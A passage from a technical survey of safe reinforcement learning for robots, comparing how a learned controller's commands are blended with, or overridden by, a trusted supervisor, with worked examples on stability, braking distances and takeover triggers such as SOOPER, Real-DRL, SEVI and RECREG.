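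The problem arises because the curve has only one peak. A curve with one peak at 30 degrees left and another at 30 degrees right would represent both ways around the pillar. Multiplying it by the learner's curve would put nearly all of the probability at 30 degrees right, and the drone would get past. Trautman recommends keeping several options in this way until the two parties' preferences are combined.

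The barrier condition would rule out the collision with the pillar if both controllers met it at every step. Each would then have to approach more slowly as the pillar got nearer, and so would their average. But the left and right turns would still cancel, and the drone could end up hovering in front of the pillar.

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a similar deadlock in a car with a guard that ignores unsafe inputs from the driver. The guard helps when an inattentive driver looks up, wrongly believes the automatic controller is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Simply averaging the two commands would produce an unsafe path. But when the car has to merge into heavy traffic, the automatic controller can't find a route that is safe enough, so it always overrides the driver and the car stays put.

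Checking the blended command is more reliable than checking the two commands separately. Guler and colleagues average the two commands, then search for the joint angles closest to the blended target that meet the barrier condition. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten participants, this filter reduced the time spent violating the safety margin and increased the smallest clearance without harming task performance. Their solver meets the condition only approximately, so they don't claim a guarantee for continuous motion.

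Their weighting rule would be a poor choice for a learning robot. It gives the automatic controller less weight the more its commands differ from the person's, which makes sense if the person is skilled. If an untrained network replaced the person, the rule would give the network the most control when its commands were most erratic.

### Stability over many steps

Safety can also fail gradually. A controller is stable if the robot settles back to its target after a small push, but the average of two stable controllers can be unstable, even without obstacles.

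Consider a machine whose command sets the rate at which its acceleration changes, $\dddot{x} = a$. Engineers call this a triple integrator. A feedback controller that brings $x$ back to zero sends

$$a = -c_0 x - c_1\dot{x} - c_2\ddot{x},$$

and the resulting motion depends on the roots of the polynomial $s^3 + c_2 s^2 + c_1 s + c_0$. The machine settles if every root has a negative real part. The Routh–Hurwitz test makes it possible to check this without finding the roots: for a cubic, all the coefficients must be positive and $c_1c_2$ must exceed $c_0$. Averaging the commands averages the coefficients.

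| Controller | Polynomial | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | $s^3+s^2+s+0.9$ | 1 > 0.9 | stable |
| Learner | $s^3+5s^2+5s+24$ | 25 > 24 | stable |
| Equal blend | $s^3+3s^2+3s+12.45$ | 9 < 12.45 | unstable |

Under the equal blend, the machine swings back and forth about once every 3.2 seconds, and the swings double in size roughly every 5.5 seconds. The same test at other weights shows that the blend is unstable for every $k$ from about 0.07 to 0.99. Each controller works well alone, but a gradual handover from one to the other would pass through that whole range.

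The example is contrived, since both controllers only just pass the test. If the supervisor's polynomial is instead $s^3+3s^2+3s+1$, which passes with 9 against 1, every blend with the same learner is stable. So a supervisor with a wide stability margin can be blended stably with a learner that would destabilise a weaker supervisor.

For most robot models, blending is also harmless if a single Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity used to analyse supervisors, decreases under both controllers. Its rate of change is linear in the command in these models, so the function also decreases under every blend, by the same argument as for the barrier condition. Separate Lyapunov functions for the two controllers aren't enough, as the triple integrator shows. A shared function is hard to find when one controller is a neural network that changes throughout training.

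Some recent methods build stability into the learning rather than assuming that averaging two stable controllers is enough to ensure it. *React to Surprises* (2025) aims for a family of learned controllers that are all stable, so that training can't produce an unstable one. *Multi-CALF* (2025) combines a policy trained for reward with one that has a statistical guarantee of reaching a goal region, and claims that the combination inherits formal stability guarantees.

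### Weaker rescues

Blending also weakens the supervisor when it is needed most. Return to the vehicle at the wall, whose supervisor can brake at 2 m/s². If the learner accelerates at 2 m/s² at the same moment and $k$ is 0.8, the vehicle brakes at only

$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 1.67 m instead of 1 m. The supervisor starts to brake 1.5 m from the wall, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

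| Supervisor weight $k$ | Net braking (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 m |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.25 m |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.67 m |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.50 m |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.00 m |
| 0.5 | 0 | never stops |

These figures assume the worst possible learner. A learner that coasted would leave the blend with 1.6 m/s² of braking at $k = 0.8$. But the supervisor is most likely to be needed when the learner is doing something wrong, so the bad case may not be rare. CHEQ, the car-racing method, caps $k$ at 0.8, so a bad command from the learner can weaken even its strongest interventions.

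A supervisor could compensate by commanding harder braking if the brakes had capacity to spare. To brake at a net 2 m/s² against this learner, it would have to command 3 m/s², which brakes limited to 2 m/s² can't deliver. Residual learning has the same problem, but worse, because a correction of 2 m/s² cancels the braking entirely.

A blended system can therefore fail to recover from states that the supervisor alone could recover from. To find out whether a blend can save the robot, an engineer should test the blend itself against the most harmful commands the learner could give. Alternatively, the system can raise $k$ to 1 in an emergency, which amounts to a takeover by the supervisor.

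### What blending offers in return

Despite these problems, one advantage of blending is that it can avoid sudden jumps in the command. A takeover may switch the command from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 2 m/s² in a single step, which puts a shock load on gears and can unbalance a legged robot. In a blend, changing the weight $k$ by $\Delta k$ changes the command by $\Delta k\,(a_S-a_L)$. If $k$ moves by at most 0.05 per step, the shift in control alone changes the acceleration in this example by at most 0.2 m/s² per step. However, the response is slow, since going from full learner to full supervisor then takes at least 20 steps.

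Another advantage is that training stays close to behaviour that already works. Cheng and colleagues show that the blended command is the one that minimises

$$\|a-a_L\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a-a_S\|^2, \qquad \text{with } k = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The blended command follows the learner's, with a penalty for deviating from the supervisor's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty alone doesn't limit how far the blended command can be from the supervisor's, because $k$ fixes that distance only as a fraction of the gap between the learner's and supervisor's commands. If the learner's command can be arbitrarily large, so can the blended command.

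Blending also makes the results of training vary less between runs. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies if they start from different random weights. Cheng and colleagues prove that blending multiplies the variance due to the learning updates by $(1-k)^2$, so at $k = 0.8$ only 4 percent of it remains.

This reliability comes with a bias toward the supervisor. If the learner sends the best possible command $a^*$, the blend misses it by $k\,|a_S-a^*|$. A learner trained inside the blend can overshoot to compensate, but only as far as its command range allows. With $k = 0.8$ and the supervisor at 0, the learner would have to send 2.5 to produce a command of 0.5, which is impossible if its limit is 1. Cheng and colleagues also give a formal bound on the bias, but its proof is questionable. The proof adds the two policies' probabilities, which describes a robot that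 picks one controller at random, whereas their method averages the commands.

Their most important result for safety concerns stability. The idea is to design the supervisor to withstand disturbances and then treat the learner as one more disturbance. They use $H_\infty$ control, a design method that minimises the effect of the worst disturbance on a linear model of the robot. The method also supplies a Lyapunov function $V(s) = s^{\mathsf T}Ps$, where $s$ is the robot's deviation from its target state and $P$ is a matrix. Their proof shows that

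$$\dot{V} \le -m\|s\|^2 + 2\|s\|\big(pD + (1-k)\,qE\big).$$

Here $m$ measures the supervisor's robustness, $D$ is the largest error in the linear model, and $E$ is the largest gap between the learner's command and the supervisor's. The constants $p$ and $q$ depend on $P$ and on how strongly commands affect the robot. The first term pulls the robot back toward the target and grows with the square of the distance, while the second grows only in proportion to it. The pull therefore wins whenever the robot is farther away than

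$$r = \frac{2}{m}\big(pD + (1-k)\,qE\big).$$

For example, if $m$, $p$ and $q$ are 1, $D$ is 0.05 and $E$ is 2, the radius is 0.1 with the supervisor alone, 0.9 at $k = 0.8$ and 2.1 at $k = 0.5$. The proof requires only that the learner stay within the gap $E$, however poorly it performs.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The supervisor must be able to stabilise the robot throughout a region that contains the whole ball of radius $r$. If $k$ falls so far that the ball outgrows this region, the guarantee no longer holds. The bound $D$ must hold for every command the learner might send, including exploration noise, so the commands need a hard limit. The robot can also leave the ball briefly, because a decrease in $V$ doesn't always mean a decrease in distance. It can't leave the smallest level set of $V$ that encloses the ball, and this set must also lie within the region where the supervisor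 can stabilise the robot.

The theorem is consistent with the unstable triple integrator, because the gap between the two commands there grows without limit as the machine moves away from its target, so no finite $E$ exists. Even if the gap were capped, the theorem would still allow the machine to swing indefinitely within bounds. Stability in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee safety, since a robot that stays within 0.9 of its target can still hit an obstacle within that distance.

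Cheng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, with a supervisor designed from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60 percent. Over six training runs for each weight $k$, the system stayed within a bounded region around its balance point, and the region shrank as $k$ rose, in line with the theorem. Scores were best at about $k = 0.8$. Lower weights gave poor and erratic results, while higher ones gave steady results but left little room for improvement.

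The best weight was similar, about 0.83, for a controller trained to save fuel in a line of cars. The experiment used recorded data from real cars on a public road, but the learned controller never drove one. On the cart-pole task, two alternatives to averaging the commands scored lower and varied more between runs. One put the penalty for straying from the supervisor into the training objective, and the other trained the network to copy the supervisor beforehand. This suggests that the supervisor helps most when it supplies part of the actual command.

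At a weight near 0.8, a hostile learner also lengthens the vehicle's stopping distance by two thirds. The tasks in these experiments didn't put the two effects in direct competition, since the cart-pole's supervisor only had to keep a pole near upright. Cheng and colleagues also say they don't know how bad a supervisor can be before it stops helping.

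## Letting the supervisor take over only when needed

In a takeover system, the motors receive either the learner's command or the supervisor's, never a blend of the two. The system has four parts: the command the learner proposes, the trigger that accepts or rejects it, the replacement command, and a condition for giving control back.

The trigger has to predict where the proposed command would lead, because a command can make a collision unavoidable even when the robot's present state is recoverable. The supervisor of the vehicle at the wall can brake at 2 m/s². At 3 m/s and 2.3 m from the wall, the vehicle is in a recoverable state, since it needs 2.25 m to stop. A trigger that checked only this state would let the learner accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. That would leave the vehicle 1.99 m from the wall at 3.2 m/s, needing 2.56 m to stop. Even if the supervisor then braked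 fully, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 1.5 m/s.

This arrangement, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, is older than its use in reinforcement learning. A simple controller that engineers trust backs up a complex one that they can't fully verify. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) name Simplex as a forerunner of shielding, the reinforcement learning term for replacing commands that could lead to a safety violation. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) build directly on Simplex but criticise later systems of the same kind for assuming that the trusted controller is safe. That assumption becomes doubtful when the real robot behaves very differently from the controller's model, for example in freezing rain.

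### Finishing the task or only getting out of trouble

Some supervisors, such as Rosenstein and Barto's ship supervisor, can finish the task by themselves. Others are recovery controllers, which only return the robot to a safe region, for example by braking to a halt or lifting an arm away from a fragile object. After a takeover, a supervisor that can finish the task may keep control until the trial ends, but a recovery controller has to give control back, or the robot will make no further progress.

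Wendl and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervisor in a simulated task where a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards. One supervisor was a policy trained on a target twice as large, so it could already roughly do the task. The other was a hand-written controller that only braked, used with an earlier takeover method called SAILR. Braking kept the robot within its safety budget, but learning was slower. The learner started from the same trained policy in both cases, though the two methods also differ in what triggers a takeover. When the learner started from random weights, it did not converge within 200 episodes under either supervisor. The starting policy therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of supervisor.

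### SOOPER: staying within a cost budget

Wendl and colleagues' own method, SOOPER, gives each trial a cost budget. The learner may drive as long as the supervisor could still finish the trial within that budget. At every step:

1. The learner proposes a command.
2. A learned model of the robot predicts the cost of this command plus the cost of letting the supervisor drive from then on.
3. SOOPER adds a penalty for model uncertainty at each predicted step, which makes the forecast pessimistic.
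4. If the cost so far plus the forecast is below the budget, the learner's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the supervisor takes over.

In symbols, the learner acts if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $Q$ the pessimistic forecast and $d$ the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the trial has cost 6 so far. Leaving the discount aside, a forecast of 3 gives a total of 9, and the learner acts. A forecast of 5 gives 11, and the supervisor takes over. Both forecasts could belong to the same command. If the model predicts a cost of 3 but has little data on that situation, the penalty may add another 2.

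The forecast assumes the supervisor controls the robot after the proposed command, because the system would hand control to the supervisor if things went wrong. This lets the learner go to places the supervisor would avoid, as long as the supervisor could get the robot out again at an acceptable cost. The factor $\gamma^t$ makes the trigger less sensitive to the forecast as the trial goes on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a forecast of 100 at step 500 adds only 0.66 to the total.

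Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem guarantees that, with probability $1-\delta$, every training episode stays within the budget. The $\delta$ accounts for the chance that the model's error margins are wrong. The budget applies to the average over random outcomes, so a single trial can exceed it without contradicting the theorem.

The proof starts from the last command the trigger accepted, when the cost so far plus the forecast was below the budget. If the supervisor takes over at the next step, the rest of the trial should cost no more on average than the forecast. This holds only if the supervisor then keeps control until the trial ends. It does so in the proof, but the rule as written appears to repeat the test at every step.

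The argument appears to have a gap, because chance influences when the supervisor takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner proposes to cross some rough ground. Half the time the crossing goes well, and the supervisor could finish the trial at no cost. Otherwise the robot gets stuck, which costs 18 whatever it does next. The forecast is 9, so the trigger accepts the command. If the crossing goes well, the cost so far is still 0, and the trigger also accepts a second command that is certain to cost 9. The average cost is then $(9+18)/2 = 13.5$, which is over the budget even though the model was perfect and the learner sent only commands that passed the test.

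The proof doesn't cover this case because it averages over all outcomes of the last accepted command, while the supervisor takes over mainly after bad outcomes. Penalizing the learner by 9 for the first gamble, whatever its outcome, would solve the problem in this example. This gap in the proof matters less for robots whose commands have predictable results.

The theory also rests on several assumptions:

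| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The supervisor meets the budget from the usual starting states, under every version of the robot that the initial model allows | The system has no safe option to fall back on, even at the first step |
| From any state, the supervisor costs no more than the best safe policy | The learner may never reach the best policy, but safety doesn't depend on this |
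| The real robot stays within the model's error margins everywhere | The forecast can be too low, so the trigger fires too late |
| The robot's mechanics are regular enough for data from one state to be informative about others | The error margins have no proof behind them |
| Random disturbances follow a bell curve of known width and are independent from step to step | The uncertainty penalty may be too small, for instance in a gust that lasts several seconds |
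| Mechanics, reward and cost change smoothly, at a known maximum rate | The proof that the learner approaches the best policy fails, but the safety proof makes no use of these rates |

The experiments don't meet all of these conditions. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, which has no proven error margins, and in some tasks the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone. To test one departure from the conditions, Wendl and colleagues added uniform random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1, and the average cost still stayed within the budget on every task.

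Their main comparison covers five simulated tasks, from swinging up a pole to driving a race car. They trained each supervisor on a robot with altered mechanics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued learning on the original robot. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and Primal-Dual. The last two are standard methods for problems with a cost budget and offer no guarantee during training. All methods started from the same policy.

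SOOPER's largest recorded cost during training stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, its final score was the best, or about equal to the best, among the methods that stayed within the budget. But each recorded cost is an average over 128 trials. If 127 trials cost 5 each and one costs 100, the average is only 5.7. The results therefore support a claim about average cost, which the theorem is also about, but provide little evidence about the worst single trial.

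### Other ways to decide when to take over

Real-DRL's trigger compares the robot's state with fixed limits, such as a maximum lean, so it doesn't need a forecast. Mao and colleagues set tighter limits inside these, and the supervisor takes over when the robot reaches the inner ones. The gap between the two sets of limits allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving the motors. For example, if the robot must not lean more than 20 degrees and the inner limit is 60 percent of that, the supervisor takes over at 12 degrees.

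This supervisor is a recovery controller that is updated at each takeover. It uses the latest sensor reading to build a linear model of the robot near its current state, then computes a feedback law that steers the robot toward a point further inside the limits, such as a lean of 6 degrees. The law has to work throughout a region around that point. If the region extends 12 degrees to either side, it runs from −6 to 18 degrees, which is within the outer limits. The learner regains control once the robot is back inside the inner limits.

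Mao and colleagues prove that the supervisor keeps the robot within the outer limits if the linear model's error has a known bound throughout the patch. They acknowledge that this can fail in unpredictable surroundings, so the system also estimates the error as it runs and adds commands to compensate.

In a test of Real-DRL, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross uneven, partly icy ground and pass four waypoints. Two earlier takeover systems failed after two waypoints, one when the robot fell and the other when it hit an obstacle. Real-DRL's supervisor completed the course alone in 55.5 seconds. Together with the learner, it took 45.3 seconds and used 19 percent less energy. The comparison includes only one result per method on one course, after 4,500 training episodes, so it doesn't show how often each method failed while learning.

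Some robots handle objects that are too hard to describe with a linear model. For these, *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change in response to the robot's commands. At each step, the method simulates the next few steps with the learner in control and adds up the discounted probabilities of failure. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy's command replaces the learner's.

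Li and colleagues train the world model on demonstrations of success and failure, and the recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping near-failures. They then freeze both, because they have too little failure data to keep adjusting the recovery policy safely.

Failure-Aware RL predicts what will happen if the learner carries on, whereas SOOPER predicts what will happen if the supervisor takes over after the proposed command. If Failure-Aware RL's world model looks five steps ahead, the warning comes too late when a rescue takes eight steps, and the system may intervene several steps earlier than necessary when a rescue takes only one.

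Li and colleagues prove that replacing risky commands helps the learner improve, but they do not prove that training is safe. Their proof assumes that the recovery policy very probably chooses a safe command in any state, which is most of what a safety proof would have to show. They built FailureBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with failures that would require a person to step in, such as an object pushed out of the workspace, and report that their method caused significantly fewer of these failures.

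A learned forecast can also be wrong because the network has never seen a similar situation. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, therefore use a trigger that fires if the predicted risk of a future violation is too high or if the network has too little evidence for its prediction. The usual way to measure model uncertainty is to compare several networks, which takes extra computing time at every step. SEVI uses a single network, an evidential critic, which outputs four numbers for each state and command: $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. From these it calculates

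$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number $\nu$ represents the amount of evidence. With $m = -2$, the predicted risk is 12 percent. If $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 2, strong evidence ($\nu = 10$) gives an uncertainty of 0.1, while weak evidence ($\nu = 0.5$) gives 2. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.5, the supervisor would take over only when the evidence is weak, even though the predicted risk is the same in both cases.

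The weakness is that the network has to learn how much evidence it has. Training penalises confident errors, but only in situations in the training data. In an unfamiliar situation, the network may output a high value of $\nu$, and the trigger would then rely on a bad forecast.

SEVI's replacement commands come from a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations of escaping near-failures. The learner regains control as soon as its proposed commands pass both tests, so control can switch back and forth rapidly. Shithil and Liu say the method can't guarantee zero violations. In two simulated manipulation tasks and one with a real arm, they report 13.4 to 57.1 percent fewer unsafe events than with recovery-based methods.

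RECREG limits the probability of failure instead of a cost. For each proposed command, it estimates the probability that the robot will ever fail if a backup policy controls it from then on. The learner may act if this probability is below an allowance for that step, and the allowances for the whole trial add up to at most $\epsilon$. If a trial has 1,000 steps and $\epsilon$ is 1 percent, equal allowances would be 1 in 100,000 per step.

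Good luck early in the trial doesn't increase the later allowances, so RECREG avoids the problem in the rough-ground example. But it requires each command to be almost perfectly safe, and distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes a very accurate model.

RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot might be allowed to enter a clean room only after disinfecting its gripper. A small automaton tracks whether the robot has done this, and RECREG treats the automaton's state as part of the robot's state.

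Goodall and Belardinelli's safety guarantees for RECREG depend on what is known before training. If the probabilities of all state changes are known, training is safe from the start. If RECREG has to estimate them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the failure probabilities directly with a critic, the proofs show only that learning converges. RECREG also trains its backup policy alongside the learner, so it may begin without a working supervisor.

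These results apply to problems with a finite number of states. In tests on such problems, Goodall and Belardinelli report that comparable methods couldn't reliably keep to the safety limit while scoring well. They also built a deep-learning version for larger problems. It reduced violations, but its guarantees depend on an accurate learned model.

### Firing too late and firing too often

A trigger can fire too late for the supervisor to prevent a failure, or it can fire when the learner is in no danger. Delays are one cause of late takeovers. If the vehicle is travelling at 3 m/s and the learner commands it to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, the trigger must reject the command when the wall is less than 2.87 m away. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, this distance grows to 3.51 m.

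Discounting can also delay the trigger. SEVI discounts future violations, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps counts as a risk of only 12 percent. A trigger with a threshold of 30 percent would not fire until 11 steps before the violation. This works only if the recovery policy can prevent the violation within those 11 steps. RECREG avoids this delay by counting a late failure as much as an early one.

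High uncertainty also does not always give a timely warning, as the failed runs in Cramer and colleagues' racing simulation showed. A trigger based on uncertainty should therefore include an estimate of whether the supervisor can still recover.

A trigger that fires too often is safe if the supervisor is, but it slows learning. If it always fires, the learner never gets to test its own commands. Even rare false alarms can interrupt most long trials. If a trigger wrongly rejects one harmless command in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the learner gets through a 1,000-step trial without interruption only 37 percent of the time. These interruptions slow learning only a little if the supervisor soon gives control back, but much more if it keeps control until the trial ends, as SOOPER's proof requires.

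Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Wendl and colleagues varied the uncertainty penalty in SOOPER on the pole task. Larger penalties kept the cost within the budget more reliably, while smaller ones gave higher scores. The penalty size given by their theorem includes the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which alone is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so a designer who followed the theory strictly could end up with a trigger that fires most of the time.

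More data can reduce both kinds of error, since a better model needs a smaller safety margin. SOOPER speeds this up by rewarding the learner for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that the learner's total shortfall over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the robot. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks toward zero if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$.

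In SOOPER's experiments, takeovers became rarer during training, partly because the learner practises in a simulation that ends whenever the supervisor would take over. Fewer takeovers can mean the learner has become safer or the trigger has become less cautious, and in SOOPER both can happen at once. Real-DRL's results are easier to interpret because its limits are fixed. On a simulated cart-pole, its supervisor was rarely active after episode 50, which means the learner was staying within the inner limits.

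### Takeover and blending on the same problems

The clearest case for takeover is a drone flying toward a pillar. If the learner steers left and the supervisor steers right, averaging their commands could send the drone straight into the pillar. With takeover, the drone follows only one of them, and either turn avoids the pillar.

But a takeover partway through the manoeuvre can still cause a collision. Suppose the learner has flown the drone to 1.5 m short of the pillar and 0.6 m to the right of its centre. To pass safely, the drone now needs to turn only 16 degrees if it goes right, but 60 degrees if it goes left. If the supervisor takes over and turns 30 degrees left as before, the drone hits the pillar. A trigger that predicts the supervisor's path, as SOOPER's does, could reject the learner's earlier commands or let the learner finish the turn. A trigger that only predicts whether the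 learner will crash wouldn't detect the problem.

Takeover also makes rescues stronger, because the learner can no longer cancel part of the supervisor's braking.

On the other hand, blending restrains the learner before an emergency begins. Suppose the supervisor commands a constant speed of 2 m/s while the learner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². After one second, a blended vehicle with $k = 0.8$ is moving at 2.4 m/s, while a vehicle controlled by the learner alone has reached 4 m/s. The blended vehicle brakes more weakly but can still stop in 2.4 m, while the other needs 4 m. Takeover is therefore safer only if the trigger accounts for the extra speed and fires early enough.

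A supervisor that is safe but slow causes fewer problems with takeover than with blending, because a fixed blend always pulls the robot toward the supervisor's slow route, while a takeover system lets the learner use a faster one until the trigger fires. In SOOPER, a cautious supervisor can even give the learner more freedom. If the budget is 10 and the supervisor would use 1 to finish the trial, the learner has nearly 9 left for trying something better. If a less careful supervisor would use 8, the learner has only 2.

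Wendl and colleagues trained three supervisors with different levels of caution for a harder version of the hazard task. The learner reached near-optimal scores within the budget under all three, even though the supervisors scored differently at the start.

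## How the learner is trained on trials it only partly controls

Under both blending and takeover, the reward depends on what the composite policy did, but training changes only the learner. Suppose a half-trained learner steers hard right on a straight road while the supervisor steers straight ahead. At $k = 0.9$, the car barely drifts and earns a good reward. The learner could then learn that steering hard right does little harm, which is true only while the supervisor has most of the control.

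### Which command to record

A blended system can store in its replay buffer either the command the motors received or the command the learner proposed. It can also store the learner's command together with $k$ and give $k$ to the learner's networks as an extra input.

Cramer and colleagues compared these options on a simulated cart-pole, where the learner must keep the pole upright and the cart near its starting point. They deliberately chose a bad supervisor that always pushes the cart left with the same force. In one test, each controller supplied half of the force throughout training, and in the other, the learner's share rose steadily.

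| Stored command | Fixed weight | Changing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Executed command | fails | fails |
| Learner's own command | succeeds | fails |
| Learner's own command and $k$ | succeeds | succeeds |

Training on executed commands fails under a fixed weight. Suppose the pole is upright and still, so the best force on the cart is 0, but the supervisor's push is −1. A learner trained on executed commands correctly learns that 0 is best and sends 0, but the motors receive the average of 0 and −1, and the pole falls. A learner trained on its own commands has records in which sending 0 moved the cart left and sending +1 kept it still, so it learns to send +1.

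That lesson no longer holds when the weight $k$ changes. The learner's +1 produces a force of −0.6 at $k = 0.8$, 0 at $k = 0.5$ and +0.6 at $k = 0.2$, so the records show different forces for the same command in the same state. To hold the cart still, the learner has to send $k/(1-k)$, which is 1 at $k = 0.5$ but only 0.25 at $k = 0.2$. A network can't output both values for the same state unless it receives $k$ as an input.

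Training on executed commands has another problem when the weight changes. At first, nearly all the executed commands are the supervisor's, so the critic has to extrapolate to estimate the value of the commands the learner would choose, and the actor follows those estimates anyway. Cramer and colleagues report that training diverged and the learner did not recover even as its share of control grew.

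This small demonstration uses a supervisor that nobody would use in practice. If the supervisor and the learner sent similar commands, the executed command would be close to both, and the choice of which command to store would matter much less. On the racing task, CHEQ, which uses $k$ as an input, had similar scores to two methods that train on executed commands, and considerably fewer training failures. But those methods also set the weight differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stored command contributed.

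Early in training there are no records at low values of $k$, so a network that is given $k$ produces commands for those values that are guesses until the handover is well under way.

### Learning through the blend

Storing executed commands can work if the algorithm takes the blend into account when it updates the actor. Zhang and colleagues train a critic on the executed commands, then work out how the learner's weights $\theta$ affect the executed command. By the chain rule,

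$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s,a) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,(1-k)\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_L(s), \qquad a = k\,a_S + (1-k)\,\pi_L(s),$$

where $\pi_L(s)$ is the learner's command in state $s$. In the cart-pole example, a good critic would prefer an executed force of 0. At $k = 0.5$, a learner that sends 0 produces −0.5, so the gradient pushes its command to the right until it reaches +1.

The stored records stay valid when $k$ changes, because they describe only how the robot responds to a force. But the learner still has to adjust. If $k$ drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the learner's output of +1 now produces a force of +0.2, and the cart starts to move right.

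The factor $1-k$ appears because it is the learner's share of control over the robot. At $k = 0.9$, changing the learner's command by 1 changes the robot's by 0.1, so the reward-driven update is a tenth of its normal size. At $k = 1$, the update is zero. Reward therefore has the least effect on the learner at the start of training, when the learner has the most to learn. Dividing the update by $1-k$ would restore its size but would magnify the critic's errors by the same factor.

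### Rosenstein and Barto's update

Imitation can fill this gap, because the supervisor's command is available at every step even if the learner has no influence on the robot. Rosenstein and Barto combine imitation with learning from reward in a single rule. With $k$ as the supervisor's share, it is

$$\Delta w = \alpha\big[(1-k)\,\delta\,(a_E-a_L) + k\,(a_S-a_L)\big]\nabla_w \pi_L(s).$$

Here $w$ are the learner's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the critic's error, which is positive when the result is better than expected. The learner's command is $a_L$, and its trial command $a_E$ is $a_L$ plus exploration noise. The first term moves the learner's command toward the trial command when $\delta$ is positive and away from it when $\delta$ is negative. The second term always moves it toward the supervisor's command.

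Suppose $k = 0.8$, the critic's error is −0.5, the supervisor's command is 1, the learner's command is 0, and the learner's trial command is 0.1. The reward term is $0.2 \times (-0.5) \times 0.1 = -0.01$ and the imitation term is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. They sum to +0.79, which, before scaling by the step size, would move the learner's command most of the way to the supervisor's.

Rosenstein and Barto compare this with the rule used in the earlier work by Clouse and Utgoff and by Benbrahim and Franklin. In that rule the critic's error multiplies both terms:

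$$\delta\big[(1-k)(a_E-a_L)+k(a_S-a_L)\big] = -0.5 \times (0.02 + 0.8) = -0.41.$$

The expression in brackets is the executed command, 0.82, minus the learner's own command, so this rule treats the executed command as if the learner had tried it. If the result is disappointing, the learner moves away from that command and therefore away from the supervisor, which supplied almost all of it.

This would make sense if the critic were right that the supervisor's command was poor. Rosenstein and Barto accept that the earlier rule may suit a designer who trusts the critic more than the supervisor and sees the supervisor mainly as a source of commands to try. But an untrained critic's errors are arbitrary, so early in training the rule can drive the learner away from good commands. The rule also barely changes the learner when the critic's error is small. An error of 0.01 moves the learner by only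 0.008, compared with 0.8 under Rosenstein and Barto's rule.

In the example, the reward term in their rule attributes the bad result to the learner's noise of 0.1, even though the supervisor contributed nearly all of the executed command. Over many steps these errors cancel, because the noise is as often negative as positive and results it didn't cause push the learner equally in both directions. Only the effect of the noise itself remains. At $k = 0.8$, the blend reduces that effect to a fifth and the rule multiplies it by another fifth, so the average reward-driven update is about 4 percent of what it would be with the learner in full control.

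The two terms also have different units. The critic's error is measured in reward, and the imitation error in degrees or metres per second. If the critic's error in the example were −50, the reward term would be −1 and the total −0.2, so the learner would move away from the supervisor under this rule too. An error that large is plausible, since Rosenstein and Barto started the critic's estimates at −1,000 in the simulated ship task. They note that in practice each term may need its own step size.

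The rule produced learners that outperformed their supervisor. In one simulation, a two-joint arm had to reach a target with as little effort as possible, measured as the torque added up over time. The supervisor moved the joints straight to their target angles, which used 258 newton-metre-seconds. After 5,000 trials, the learner used 228 and 229 in two sample runs, and the best solution Rosenstein and Barto observed used 216. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 trials.

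A simpler approach is to imitate first and learn from reward afterwards. Rosenstein and Barto tried this on the ship task, with 1,000 trials under full supervision followed by reinforcement learning alone. The learner then appeared to do much better than one trained with both terms from the start. But the ship's performance did not improve during those first 1,000 trials, and the total reward over the run was lower. The second stage also removes the supervisor's protection all at once, which matters more for a drone than for a simulated ship.

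### Why imitation has to fade

Imitation with a constant weight holds a good learner back. Suppose the learner drives alone, the best command is 1 and the supervisor's is 0. If the learner minimises

$$(a_L-1)^2+\lambda\,(a_L-0)^2,$$

it settles at $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ it stops halfway, and with $\lambda = 0.25$ it gets to 0.8. It reaches the best command only if $\lambda$ falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the imitation weight equal to $k$, so that imitation ends when the supervisor's share of control does. Rosenstein and Barto's rule has the same property.

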